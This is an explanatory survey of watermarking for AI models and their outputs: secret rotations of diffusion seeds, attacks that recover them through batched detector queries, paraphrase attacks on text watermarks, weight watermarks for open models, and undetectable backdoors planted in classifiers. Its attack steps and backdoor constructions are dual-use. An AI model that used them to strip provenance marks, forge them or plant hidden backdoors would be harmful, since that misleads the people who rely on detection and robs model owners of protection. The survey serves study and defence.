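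Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the marked seed is (0.1, 2.0) and the secret rotation is 45 degrees. The generator receives about (−1.34, 1.48), and the attacker sees two large numbers. If he flips the sign of the first, he changes the seed by a length of 2.7. The detector reverses the rotation and gets (2.0, 0.1). Both signs are still positive, so the attack fails. A change of just over 0.1 in the right direction would have flipped one of them, but he doesn't know the direction.

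The proof covers attackers who have collected many marked pictures but cannot use the detector. It has three steps:

1. Perfectly random seeds are equally likely to point in any direction, both before and after rotation, so rotated seeds reveal nothing about A.
2. The attacker's change is therefore independent of A. When the detector reverses the rotation, the change points in a random direction, exactly as noise would.
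3. The real seeds are only pseudorandom. But if an attacker did noticeably better against them than noise of the same length, somebody could use him to distinguish the code from coin tosses, which the code's security rules out.

The last step needs a condition that Lee and colleagues call "well-behaved", which means that, with high probability, every reading within a fixed distance of the original codeword counts as marked. They give an example of a detector that violates it by rejecting any seed whose difference from a codeword looks like the sum of two other codewords. An attacker can remove the mark from one seed by adding a tiny multiple of two other marked seeds. The rotation doesn't prevent this, because rotating a sum gives the same result as adding the rotated parts.

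The matrix has 268 million entries, takes up 1.07 gigabytes, and adds about 1.1 seconds per picture when used. This secret meets both conditions against an attacker who has only pictures, because the sign-flipping attack needs the hidden axes and the pictures don't reveal them. Lee and colleagues suspected that the detector's verdicts might reveal the axes.

### Recovering the rotation from the detector

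Two of the same researchers confirmed this in October 2026. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) first sets out a series of security games, each of which gives the attacker something more. It defines the first four formally and leaves REM3 as an open problem. The table also lists a scheme that meets each definition. Gaussian Shading is an older watermark that also uses signs, and in practice its owners often reuse its random values.

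| Game | What the attacker has | What he must do | Scheme that withstands him |
|---|---|---|---|
| IND0 | One seed | Tell whether it is marked | Gaussian Shading |
| IND1 | Many marked and unmarked seeds | Tell whether a new seed is marked | PRC watermark |
| REM1 | Many marked and unmarked seeds | Remove the mark from a new seed with a small change | PRC watermark with a secret rotation |
| REM2 | The same, plus verdicts on one batch of queries | The same as in REM1 | PRC watermark with an extra rotation for each picture |
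| REM3 | The same, but he can choose each query after seeing earlier verdicts | The same as in REM1 | None yet |

Anyone can remove a mark with enough noise, so the removal games compare the attacker with noise. A scheme is c-secure if, for every efficient attacker and every length σ,

Pr[attack of length σ succeeds] − Pr[noise of length cσ succeeds] ≤ a negligible amount

Here "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys get longer. The secret rotation achieves c = 1 in REM1. In REM2 it fails, because an attacker can find A as follows:

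1. Take one marked seed and choose a noise level that should push it just to the edge of detection.
2. Add a different random noise vector to each of millions of copies and submit them all.
3. Keep the noise vectors that made the detector miss the mark.
4. Look for the directions in which these vectors look least like a bell curve, using independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals.

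The noise vectors that succeed tend to have unusually large components along the hidden axes, because those components flip the signs. Along other directions they look more like ordinary noise. The directions the analysis finds are therefore approximately the rows of A.

Lee and Chang ran the attack with d² queries, where d is the number of dimensions. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, that is 268 million queries, and the attack took about 23 hours on five graphics processors. They measured how well the recovered axes matched the true ones on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.008. The match averaged 0.987 for a code that tolerates 1% wrong signs and 0.871 for one that tolerates 30%. The second figure is more relevant because they estimate that the real code tolerates about 31%.

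These results break the proof's secrecy guarantee, but they don't show how easily an attacker could then remove marks. With a match of 0.871, his estimate of each hidden number is typically off by about 0.5. To flip the easiest 30% of signs, he must find the numbers within 0.39 of zero, so he would often choose the wrong ones. More queries would improve his estimate of the axes, and he would need to estimate them only once because the owner uses the same rotation for every picture.

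Attacking a real service would also be harder than the 23 hours suggest. Finishing in that time requires over 3,000 queries a second, so the experiment must have given seeds straight to the detector. A public detector takes pictures, and Lee and Chang's generator needs 2.5 seconds to make each one. Making 268 million would take one processor 21 years, or a thousand processors about eight days. The service would have to examine all those pictures too, and might notice the attack. However, Lee and Chang point out that the attacker can spread a batch over many accounts, because no query depends on the answer to another. The attack would take 16 times as many queries for Stable Diffusion XL, which has four times as many dimensions.

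### A new rotation for each picture

Lee and Chang's remedy is to stop relying on one rotation. The owner draws a fresh random number r for each picture and divides the seed into two halves, X₁ and X₂. The signs of X₁ encode r with the pseudorandom code. The signs of X₂ come from a keyed function of r. The owner generates a rotation B from r, applies it to the second half only, and then applies the permanent rotation A to everything:

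Y = (X₁, X₂B)A

The detector reverses A and decodes r from the first half. It can then regenerate B, reverse it, and check the signs of the second half. The scheme still needs the permanent rotation A because the detector must read r before it can regenerate B. Without A, the attacker could flip the smallest numbers in the first half.

The new design protects A by making the second half fail first. In one version, the first half tolerates about 31% wrong signs and the second about 26%. Random noise affects both halves almost equally, so noise that flips 28% of the signs makes only the second half fail, and noise that flips 35% makes both fail. The first half therefore almost never decides the verdict, and the verdicts reveal almost nothing about its axes. They can reveal B, but B changes with each picture. The gap between the two tolerances is 0.05, and the proof requires it to exceed √(ln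 d × ln ln d / d), which is 0.037 for 16,384 dimensions.

By the theorem, the scheme is √2-secure in REM2. For example, an attack of length 10 removes the mark no more often than noise of length 14.1, apart from a negligible difference. The factor of √2 arises because B mixes directions within the second half's part of the space but never moves that part, so an attacker may learn where it is and put his whole change there. Noise spreads its squared length equally over both halves, so it needs a total length of 10√2 to put 10 into one of them. The attacker still doesn't know the axes within the second half for a new picture. Lee and Chang call the factor tight because an attacker who knows the two parts of the space can achieve it.

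The recovery attack achieved a match of at most 0.01 on the new scheme, close to guessing. The sign-flipping attack did no better than noise. At length 30, sign-flipping and noise each removed 8% of marks that carry no message.

An attacker who can adapt his queries may still succeed. Lee and Chang outline how he could first learn the second half's axes for one picture, then send changes that avoid them. Only the first half can then fail, so he can learn the permanent rotation from the verdicts. They argue that adaptive attacks are hard to run in parallel, because each query depends on the previous answer, and suggest limiting the number of queries per account. But the attack they outline seems to need only two large batches of queries, with one pause between them, and an attacker could spread each batch over many accounts as before.

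### A secret choice of components

Rotations protect a mark against removal, but an attacker can still forge it by copying it unchanged, as Eve did earlier by reusing the signs of Camille's seed. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a defence called Tripwire-WM, which ties the mark to what the picture shows.

The owner first generates a draft picture, and a hashing network condenses its content into 128 bits. The owner writes these bits, with error correction, into the sizes of the seed's numbers, which the PRC watermark leaves unused. A keyed generator supplies a reference size for each number, and the owner either keeps it or swaps it for its mirror image in the distribution, so that 0.1 becomes 1.75 and vice versa. The sizes still follow the same bell curve. The owner then generates the final picture from the new seed. A verifier reads the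 128 bits back and compares them with the picture's content. If Eve has moved the seed to a different picture, the bits and the content don't match, and the verifier reports a forgery.

In a test on everyday scenes, the detector for the PRC watermark alone accepted 95.6% of forgeries that reused a seed with a new prompt. Tripwire-WM accepted 1.4% and reported 94.3% as forged. On a set of more artistic prompts, Tripwire-WM accepted 13.4%.

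The scheme has two secrets, an ordinary cryptographic key and the hashing network. The forger knows how the owner trains such networks, but not the trained weights or which three image encoders the network uses to describe a picture's content. Wang and colleagues state that this second secret has "no computational guarantee". They say that owners can choose from dozens of public encoders. If there were 40, an owner could choose three in 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 ways, so the choice would amount to about 13 bits.

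Most of the protection comes from the small secret, which is the choice of encoders. The trained weights have vastly more possible values, but they add little protection once the encoders are known. Wang and colleagues tested forgers who also adjusted each pixel by up to two levels out of 255, so that the encoders would describe the forgery like the original picture. When forgers attacked all three encoders without the trained weights, 60.2% of their forgeries were accepted, compared with 82.6% when they had the whole network. When they attacked only one of the three encoders, no more than 9.2% were accepted, even with larger adjustments.

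Thirteen bits can be enough if the forger cannot test his guesses, and Wang and colleagues assume that he cannot query the verifier. If he could, he might submit one forgery for each of the 9,880 combinations and retest those that passed. This would take about 27,000 times fewer queries than Lee and Chang needed to recover the rotation. The owner can make guessing harder by training private encoders. A forger might instead attack many public encoders at once, a possibility that Wang and colleagues leave for future work.

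They also tried a check that doesn't depend on secrecy. It lightly denoises the picture and reports a forgery if the hash changes too much. None of the adjusted forgeries passed, even when the forger had the whole hashing network, and the check wrongly flagged 0.4% of genuine pictures. But these forgers did not know about the check, and others have defeated similar denoising defences by adapting to them.

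### Several secrets from one key

An owner who needs several secrets doesn't have to store them all. The chip watermark in *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* puts separate marks into the placement of cells, the clock wiring and the signal routing. It derives a key for each stage from one 32-byte master key K:

K_stage = HMAC-SHA256(K, design identifier, nonce, stage name)

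HMAC-SHA256 is a standard message authentication code, and the nonce is a public random number that changes with every run. Someone who learns the placement key can't calculate K or the routing key from it. The identifier and nonce give each design, and each new version, its own keys. Within a stage, further labels separate the key's uses, such as choosing which cells carry the mark and setting their order.

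The inputs need an unambiguous format. If a program joined them directly, the pairs (ab, c) and (a, bc) would both become "abc" and produce the same key. The chip scheme puts each input's length in front of it, which gives 2ab1c and 1a2bc.

Proving ownership requires a match in at least two of the three stages. An attacker who discovers the placement key and erases that mark still has to destroy one of the other two, which he can't locate with the placement key. If he obtains K, he can derive all the keys, so using several keys never makes the total secret longer than 32 bytes.

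Lee and Chang's scheme draws three separate keys, for the code, the permanent rotation and the keyed function. An owner could derive all three from one master key in the same way. An attacker who then recovered the rotation through the detector would not learn the other two keys. But he could still flip signs in the first half without them, so separate keys would limit what he learned but would not save the watermark.

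## What has been proved about attackers who hold the weights

The proofs for rotated image watermarks cover attackers who have watermarked images and perhaps a detector's outputs. An attacker who downloads a language model, by contrast, has all its weights and can run it on their own machine. Many text watermarks change how the program picks each token, so this attacker can avoid them by running the model with ordinary sampling code. A watermark must be in the weights to survive this.

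### A provable watermark for open models

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, proved how far an attacker must move the weights to remove one such mark. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Some models add a constant, called a bias, to each token's score. The owner draws a random number for each token from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation ε, and adds these numbers to the original biases w:

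w′ = w + Δ

The list Δ is the key. The owner can read the mark in two ways:

- With a suspect model's biases z, the owner projects the difference z − w onto the key by computing (z − w)·Δ. An exact copy of the marked model gives about ε²n, where n is the number of tokens. The owner accepts the mark if the result is at least a fixed fraction of ε²n and z is not too far from w′.
- With text alone, the owner adds up the key's numbers for the distinct tokens in the text. If the key has 0.6 for "river", −0.2 for "stone" and 0.5 for "cloud", a text with those three tokens scores 0.9. Marked models favour tokens with positive numbers, so their texts tend to score above zero.

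The theorem assumes that, once the attacker has seen the marked biases w′, his uncertainty about the original ones is a bell curve centred on w′ with standard deviation ε in every direction. It measures lost quality by the distance between the attacker's biases and the original ones. With n biases, any efficient attacker who removes the mark with more than negligible probability must end up at a distance of order εn/√(log n) from the original, whereas the owner moved the biases only about ε√n to insert the mark.

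To see why, write v for the step from the released biases back to the original ones, and u for the attacker's change. The owner's reading is

‖v‖² − u·v

The first term is about ε²n. As far as the attacker knows, v is equally likely to point in any direction, so the second term is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation ε‖u‖. He needs the second term to be large and positive, and he controls only the length of u.

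Suppose there are n = 50,000 tokens and the owner's threshold is half of ε²n. The owner moved the biases by ε√n, or about 224ε. The boundary between marked and unmarked is halfway back along that move and perpendicular to it, so an attacker with the key would have to move the biases only 112ε. An attacker without the key has to pick a direction at random, and in 50,000 dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the owner's. A random step of 5,000ε crosses the boundary about once in 3.5 million attempts. A step of 25,000ε crosses it 16% of the time, but it is over 200 times as long as the step needed with the key. In the 2017 projection scheme, the corresponding factor was about seven. The factor is larger here because all 50,000 numbers carry a single yes-or-no mark instead of 256 bits.

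### The assumption that carries the proof

Using a bell curve centred on the released biases means assuming that the attacker has no other information about the original ones, but he often has very good information. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenMarkX* that most open language models, including the standard versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral, have no biases in the output layer, so an owner who wants to use the scheme has to add them. The attacker then knows that every original bias was zero, and he can recover the unmarked model by deleting the added biases. This moves the biases by 224ε, exactly as far as the owner moved them, and improves the model's quality.

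Models that do have output biases are not much safer, though the argument for this is not in either paper. The attacker can replace the biases with any guess that does not depend on the key, such as the biases from an earlier version of the model. The owner's reading is then close to zero, and the model is damaged only by the error in the guess. That damage would be as large as the theorem guarantees only if the guess were wrong by roughly 68ε per token, ignoring constant factors. With ε = 0.5, that is an error of 34, enough to multiply a token's odds by more than 10¹⁴, and almost any sensible guess would be closer.

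Distance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so an attacker can add 100 to every bias without changing the model's output. With 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.5, this moves the biases by about 22,400, and the detector in the proofs rejects anything more than 12,500 from the marked model. The owner would then fail to find the mark in the weights, though the attack does not affect reading it from text. Subtracting the average bias before each reading of the weights would fix this.

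Christ and colleagues prove a separate theorem for reading the mark from text. It covers only attackers who change the output biases, requires sufficiently varied text, and assumes that the tokens' contributions to the score are independent. They argue that an attacker who removed the mark by changing other weights could use the altered model to learn how to remove it by changing the biases alone, but they leave a formal proof to later work.

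In the researchers' experiments on two OPT models, the owner detected at least 80% of responses of about 300 tokens when ε was 0.5 or more. When an attacker added random noise as large as the owner's, detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6. With noise twice as large and ε = 1, the text scored zero out of 100 for quality, and the owner still detected at least half of it. These results agree with the theorem, but the geometry gives the most protection against random noise, and the researchers did not try resetting the biases. They acknowledge that the formal guarantee is also weak at this scale. Their bound on missed detections is exp(−ε⁴T) for T distinct tokens. At ε = 0.3, the bound is still 37% with about 125 distinct tokens, and most of their responses had fewer than 100.

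### Noise inside the network

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add the noise to one matrix inside the network, so there is no extra term for an attacker to delete. The key ξ is a list of random numbers with standard deviation σ, one for each weight in the matrix. To test a text y written in reply to a prompt x, the owner takes the unmarked model and computes the gradient g of the text's log-probability. The gradient shows which small changes to the weights would make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, those changes should tend to point the same way as the key. The test score is

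ψ = ξ·g / (σ‖g‖)

For example, if g = (3, 4), ξ = (0.2, 0.1) and σ = 0.1, the score is (0.6 + 0.4)/(0.1 × 5) = 2. Chance alone gives a score that high 2.3% of the time.

That false-positive rate is exact. A key drawn independently of the text is equally likely to point in any direction, so ψ follows a standard normal distribution whether a person or another model wrote the text. This matters if a school wants to use the test against a student. But the guarantee depends on keeping the key secret, because someone who knows it could write a text that gets a high score.

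Much less has been proved about detecting marked text. Block and colleagues bound the detection rate for a simplified model whose scores depend linearly on the marked weights, which is a reasonable approximation only when the noise is small. They prove nothing about an attacker who edits the weights, and their robustness experiments changed the text instead. The test on Llama 3.1-8B kept much of its power even with half the tokens corrupted. The owner should also know the prompt, although changing or removing some of its tokens made little difference. The mark had little effect on quality. The marked Llama model solved 61.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 63.0% for the original, and two other models did slightly better with the mark.

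An attacker with the weights would first look for the unmarked model. The unmarked models in these experiments are public, so anyone could subtract their weights from the marked ones and obtain the key exactly. A developer who marks a new model avoids this by never releasing the unmarked weights, which then become part of the secret, as in *TATTOOED*.

One variant of the scheme restricts the noise to the directions in which the matrix has the least effect. That lets the owner add more noise without harming the model, but an informed attacker could compute those directions from the released matrix and remove everything along them. Doing so might harm the model, however. When Block and colleagues replaced these components with noise, the model did well on one benchmark and extremely poorly on another.

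Other open-model watermarks have no comparable theory. Their owners train the model to imitate a watermarked teacher, and ordinary editing of the weights weakens the mark. At a 5% false-positive rate, Xue and colleagues' new method detected 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, while the best earlier methods detected 48% and 23%. When the researchers averaged the marked weights equally with the unmarked ones, the new method detected 57%, and the others at most 34%.

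### A limit on every output watermark

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it from an output without making the output significantly worse. They prove that, under their assumptions, no strong watermark exists, even if the detector's key is secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the owner used.

The attacker has a tool that makes small random edits and a judge that scores how well a text answers the prompt. He starts with the marked text and repeats two steps:

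1. He replaces a short passage, for example with words from a small open model.
2. He keeps the edit if the judge rates the new text at least as highly as the original, and otherwise tries again.

The edited text need not keep the original's meaning. If the task was to write an essay, a different essay that would get the same grade is good enough. After enough edits, the text depends only on the editing tool and the judge, neither of which depends on the key. A usable detector rarely detects a watermark in text chosen without the key, since otherwise it would flag innocent people's writing. It therefore usually detects none in the attacker's text either, however long the key is.

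The theorem has three conditions:

- The detector accepts any given unmarked text with a probability of at most p.
- Each edit preserves quality with a probability of at least q.
- Edits can lead from any good answer to any other without getting stuck in a cycle. The number of steps it takes to forget the starting text is at most t.

The attacker then needs on the order of t/q edits and succeeds with probability of about (1 − p)/2. If the false-positive rate p is 10%, his chance is about 45%. The half arises because the theorem requires the third condition only for answers of at least median quality. If the condition also holds for poorer answers, his chance approaches 1 − p.

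If a prompt has only one correct answer, every edit spoils it and the attack fails, but nobody can watermark that answer either. The main difficulty is that the theorem doesn't estimate t, the number of edits needed before the text no longer depends on the original. If t is in the billions, the attack is impractical.

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on three text watermarks in Llama 2 7B. It lowered the average detection scores from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above chance to below 1.65, a common threshold for detection, for all three. GPT-4 rated the edited texts slightly worse than the originals, by less than 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. In all 40 comparisons, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text to text the small editing model wrote alone, so that model could not have produced the edited texts by itself.

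Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, got results much less favorable to the attacker. They edited texts up to 1,000 times, then used language models to identify which of two starting texts each one came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, so the edits had not come close to erasing the traces of the original. The best automatic judge of quality scored only about 77% against human ratings. The attack removed 26% of the watermarks on average, and only about 10% after people excluded the texts whose quality had dropped.

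The first of these findings is only limited evidence against the attack, because an edited essay can lose its watermark and still keep its subject and structure. Erasing every trace of the original would remove the watermark, but the attack doesn't have to go that far. The removal rates are more direct evidence, but they depend heavily on which model is the judge. The judges in that study were models from 2025 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expected the attack to become easier as models improved.

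Neither paper applies the argument to a model's weights, but it helps to explain why some weight watermarks fail so easily. Randomly reordering the neurons always preserves quality, and after a single step the new order is independent of the old one. But reordering never changes the function the model computes, so it can't remove a mark from a quantity that it leaves unchanged. To remove such a mark, the attacker would have to move among models that behave differently, for example by fine-tuning, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long that would take.

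### Hidden mechanisms that a weight-holder cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) answer a version of the question of whether an owner could hide the presence of a keyed mechanism from someone who has every weight. In their version, the mechanism is malicious. A bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get whatever answer it wants on any application by altering the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

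Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company adds a routine that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier. The bank can't discover the backdoor by sending inputs, because it can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Even if it reads the whole program, it can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, and seeing some altered applications doesn't help it make new ones.

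But a bank that reads the program can see the routine and delete it without breaking the signature scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues make "no effort to hide" the routine from someone with white-box access, and claim only that it is undetectable through queries.

Their second result does hold against a bank with all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random. In one type, the decision is the sign of

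Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws each list gᵢ from a bell curve and trains only the outer weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector and draws the lists so that adding this vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses each cosine's sign and therefore the decision. Distinguishing these lists from honest ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The dishonest trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

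Unlike the signature version, this backdoor can be copied, because its secret vector is the same for every input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the alteration can subtract the original from the altered version and add the difference to any other application. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could resist both copying and full inspection in networks trained in the usual way, and how well their white-box backdoors would survive further training.

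The bank can disable even an undetectable backdoor. It can make several copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the company's alteration, the backdoor stops working. The method fails if the company can make larger alterations without anybody noticing, and too much noise also spoils decisions on unaltered applications.

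Resistance to fine-tuning is a separate property. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. This stops a thief who relies on further training, but not one who edits the weights by hand or trains a new network to imitate the old one.

### A signature checker as a watermark

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, use the signature construction to protect owners. A checking circuit runs beside an ordinary image classifier. When an auditor submits a trigger image with the owner's signature, the circuit replaces the classifier's answer with a prearranged wrong label. In the experiments, all 100 signed images produced their prearranged labels. With invalid signatures, 14% of the labels matched on a ten-class task and none matched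 on a harder one.

Proofs show that the watermark is undetectable to someone who can only query the model, and that it survives any change to the classifier. The second proof is short because the watermark's circuit doesn't use the classifier's weights. However, that proof assumes that a thief leaves the circuit alone, which he has no reason to do. Because the two are independent, he can remove the circuit and keep the classifier's full accuracy of 92.3% on the ten-class task. He could also attach his own circuit, with his own public key, and claim the model.

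This gap is serious because the threat model describes a thief who gets the model through malware or an insider. Such a thief would normally have the files, but the proof of undetectability assumes he can only query the model. Ngo and colleagues list the need for black-box access as a limitation and leave white-box attackers to future work. The proofs do apply to a thief who runs the stolen program without looking inside it.

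The same objection applies to their scheme for authenticating users, in which the circuit scrambles the classifier's answers unless the user has a valid key. Without a key, accuracy on the ten-class task drops to 9.9%, about chance, but a user who has the weights can read the answers before they reach the circuit.

An owner might try to hide the signature-checking circuit by blending it into the network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network only four layers deep can check some lattice-based signatures, so the circuit would fit inside most modern classifiers without making them deeper. They don't prove that blending it in would hide it. Even if it did, a thief could train a new model on the old one's outputs for ordinary images. Because those images carry no valid signature, the outputs are identical to an unmarked classifier's, and the new model could not learn the watermark from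 them.

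## Where the secret is kept in deployed models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the weights, the key and the detector to itself. If it installs the model on customers' devices or publishes the weights, it loses some of that control:

| Setting | Who holds the key | Who can query the check | Can the owner replace the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind an interface, with a mark in its output | The provider | Anyone the provider admits | For new output only |
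| Model on a customer's device, with an integrity check | The owner and the device | Anyone who controls the device | Yes, with an update that also re-marks the weights |
| Downloadable weights with an ownership mark | The owner or a registrar | Usually nobody else before a dispute | No |

### Replacing a key

A provider can quickly change the key for its output watermark, but text that people have already copied still carries the old mark. The detector therefore has to try every key the provider has used, and each extra key adds to the risk of flagging human writing by mistake. Keeping the false-positive rate at 1% requires a score 2.33 standard deviations above chance with one key, and about 3.14 with twelve monthly keys. With the higher threshold, a passage has to be about 1.8 times as long to be detected half the time. If someone steals a key, they can keep producing text with the old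 mark after the provider has changed keys. The provider can stop accepting the stolen key, but then it can no longer recognise its own text from the period when it used that key.

When a model runs on a customer's device, keeping the key inside a chip makes it harder to steal. An update can deliver a new key and weights re-marked with it, but a customer who has extracted the old key can refuse the update and keep using the old model.

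The owner of published weights can't replace the mark. It consists of values in the weight file that the owner trained or edited to match one key. Using a new key on the existing copies would produce random bits, and the owner can't recall those copies.

Publishing the same model again with a different mark could even help an attacker, who can compare the two versions as colluding customers would. If each mark changes 512 weights at secret positions, the two files differ in at most 1,024 places, all of them marked. If each mark is instead spread over all the weights, averaging the files halves the strength of each mark.

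### Who can use the detector

Several providers now mark text because the European Union's AI Act requires it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among plausible next words. The watermark calculates those numbers from a key and the few preceding words, so anyone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match the key. Other providers use different keys, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise their text.

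The mark contains no user identifier, so nobody can use it to blame a particular account. For marks that do contain one, *Pin It on Anyone* calls such blame a direct threat when people can download the unmarked base model for comparison, and an insider threat when they can't.

The software that picks the words needs access to the watermark key. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, marked Claude text is also available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so the key, or a service that applies it, is probably in several companies' data centres.

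Access to text detectors is still limited. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and for some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October 2026 and is giving researchers access to the detector first, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

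In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a representative first said that text from the Gemini API had no watermark, then checked with colleagues and said that it did. The person asking ran a small game and had to document for EU law that its text was watermarked. A later answer confirmed that no public tool can check for the watermark. Google's open-source text detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys.

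Image and audio detectors are much more open. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a detector that the company launched in 2025, tested with journalists, and is now opening to everyone. It checks images, video and audio, including files from partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. OpenAI also has a public tool for checking images and, since July 2026, audio. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes an interface that lets developers automate these checks.

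Automated checks are convenient for newsrooms, but they also make it practical to send a detector large batches of queries. Lee and Chang used such queries to recover a secret rotation from a different watermark, so their attack doesn't show that SynthID would fail in the same way. They also point to reverse-SynthID, an open-source program that approximates Google's detector. An attacker can query this program as often as they like without Google seeing the queries.

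A detector doesn't need a secret if it checks a digital signature. Anthropic and OpenAI attach signed labels called Content Credentials to some files. Anyone can verify these labels, but taking a screenshot removes them. Cryptographers have also found ways to embed a signature in the words of a text. Only the provider can produce this signature, which prevents forgery, but anyone can check it, so someone who wants to remove it can test each edit on their own computer until the check fails.

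Another option is to let the person who needs the check hold the secret. Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet*, criticise many proposals for not specifying who may mark a text or look for the mark. They suggest watermarks for cases where the person checking controls part of the prompt. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar method in which teachers and conference organisers hide watermarking instructions in a document. If a student gives the document to a language model, the answer carries the teacher's mark. The teacher can use a new secret for every assignment, but a student who knows about the method can look for the hidden instructions and delete them.

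### Attacks chosen from the design

An attacker who has no detector can still learn a lot from a provider's description of its watermark. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, from November 2026, tests an attacker who reads the design and then decides whether to forge the mark or erase it. The table gives the best result of each kind for seven text watermarks in a small language model, OPT-1.3B:

| What decides which words the key favours | Forgeries accepted | Signal erased |
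|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the list is fixed (Unigram) | 100% | 15% |
| The previous word (KGW-1) | 94% | 37% |
| The previous few words (KGW-4) | 5% | 93% |
| The previous few words (SynthID) | 6% | 66% |
| The meaning of the text so far (SIR) | 87% | 25% |
| The meaning of the previous sentence (SemStamp) | 96% | 100% |
| The grammar of the previous sentence (KeyedLex) | 33% | 53% |

The forgery column uses a detector that wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary texts. The last column gives the loss in the detector's advantage over guessing. For example, if the detector ranked a marked text above an unmarked one 98% of the time before the attack and 74% afterwards, its advantage fell by half, from 48 points to 24.

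A fixed list of favoured words is easy to forge because an attacker can find the words by counting which ones recur across texts. When the favoured words depend on several previous words, the same combination rarely comes up twice, so the attacker has little to count. But changing one word then alters the calculation for the words that follow, so a paraphrase destroys most of the mark. SemStamp's detector checks for the mark sentence by sentence, so deleting the punctuation erases it completely.

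KeyedLex, the paper's own scheme, sorts sentences into four groups by their mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes. Each group has a secret list of favoured words, and each sentence uses the list for the previous sentence's group. The detector tries all four lists, so it can often find the mark even if someone has reworded the previous sentence. Everything is public except the seed that generates the lists.

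The forger's success rate rose from 30% to 33% when he knew exactly how the scheme groups sentences, a difference that chance could explain with 600 texts per test. Even with the real lists, the same kind of forger succeeded only 56% of the time, so part of the scheme's apparent security comes from the forger's weakness. His 33% without the lists is more than half of that rate. With a larger model, Mistral-7B, a forger who trained a copy of the model on 10,000 marked texts reached 56% without the lists.

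OpenAI's own watermark is also easy to weaken by editing, even if the key stays secret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

### A key made of positions

A specification from the standards body MPAI defines a key for each of three methods of tracing models whose weights a verifier can read. One key is the secret matrix of the 2017 scheme, another is a set of trigger images with their labels, and the third, used in No-Constraint Traceability, is a list of randomly chosen positions among the weights.

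The owner can watermark the model by writing new values at these positions, or fingerprint it by recording the existing values without changing them. In both cases, the verifier reads the same positions in a suspect model and calculates how closely the values there correlate with those the owner wrote or recorded.

In tests with 512 positions, the correlation in one image classifier stayed at 0.998 after ten more rounds of training. In a smaller classifier, marked before training, it was about 0.71 after one further round and still about 0.71 after ten. The specification counts a match as a detection if it is significant at the 5% level, which would wrongly flag about one unrelated model in 20. This threshold is needlessly lax. With 512 values, chance correlations are typically around 0.04, so an owner could require 0.3, which unrelated models would reach less than once in a billion tries.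 In the published tests, every copy altered by noise, further training, rounding or pruning scored above 0.6.

Those tests, and another for overwriting, do not include reordering the neurons, so the owner of a shuffled model would have to realign it first.

One advantage of a fingerprint key over a watermark key is that its owner can replace it after release. If an opponent learns the 512 positions, the owner can pick 512 others from the original file, and they will work on every copy in circulation. But anyone else with the file can do the same, so the fingerprint shows that two models are related but not who made the original.

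### Showing the key in a dispute

An owner who sues over a stolen model has to convince a judge that the key works. The other side will want to examine the key, and if the owner hands it over, they could remove the mark from copies that nobody has found yet. With the key to the 2017 scheme, an attacker can remove the mark with a change only about a seventh as large as the one needed without it. An owner could embed several marks with separate keys and reveal one per dispute, but each mark uses some of the model's capacity.

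A trusted third party can read the watermark and report only the result, but the opponent then has to trust that result. A break-in at the third party would also expose the keys of everyone who used its service, and none of them could change the key in a model they had already released.

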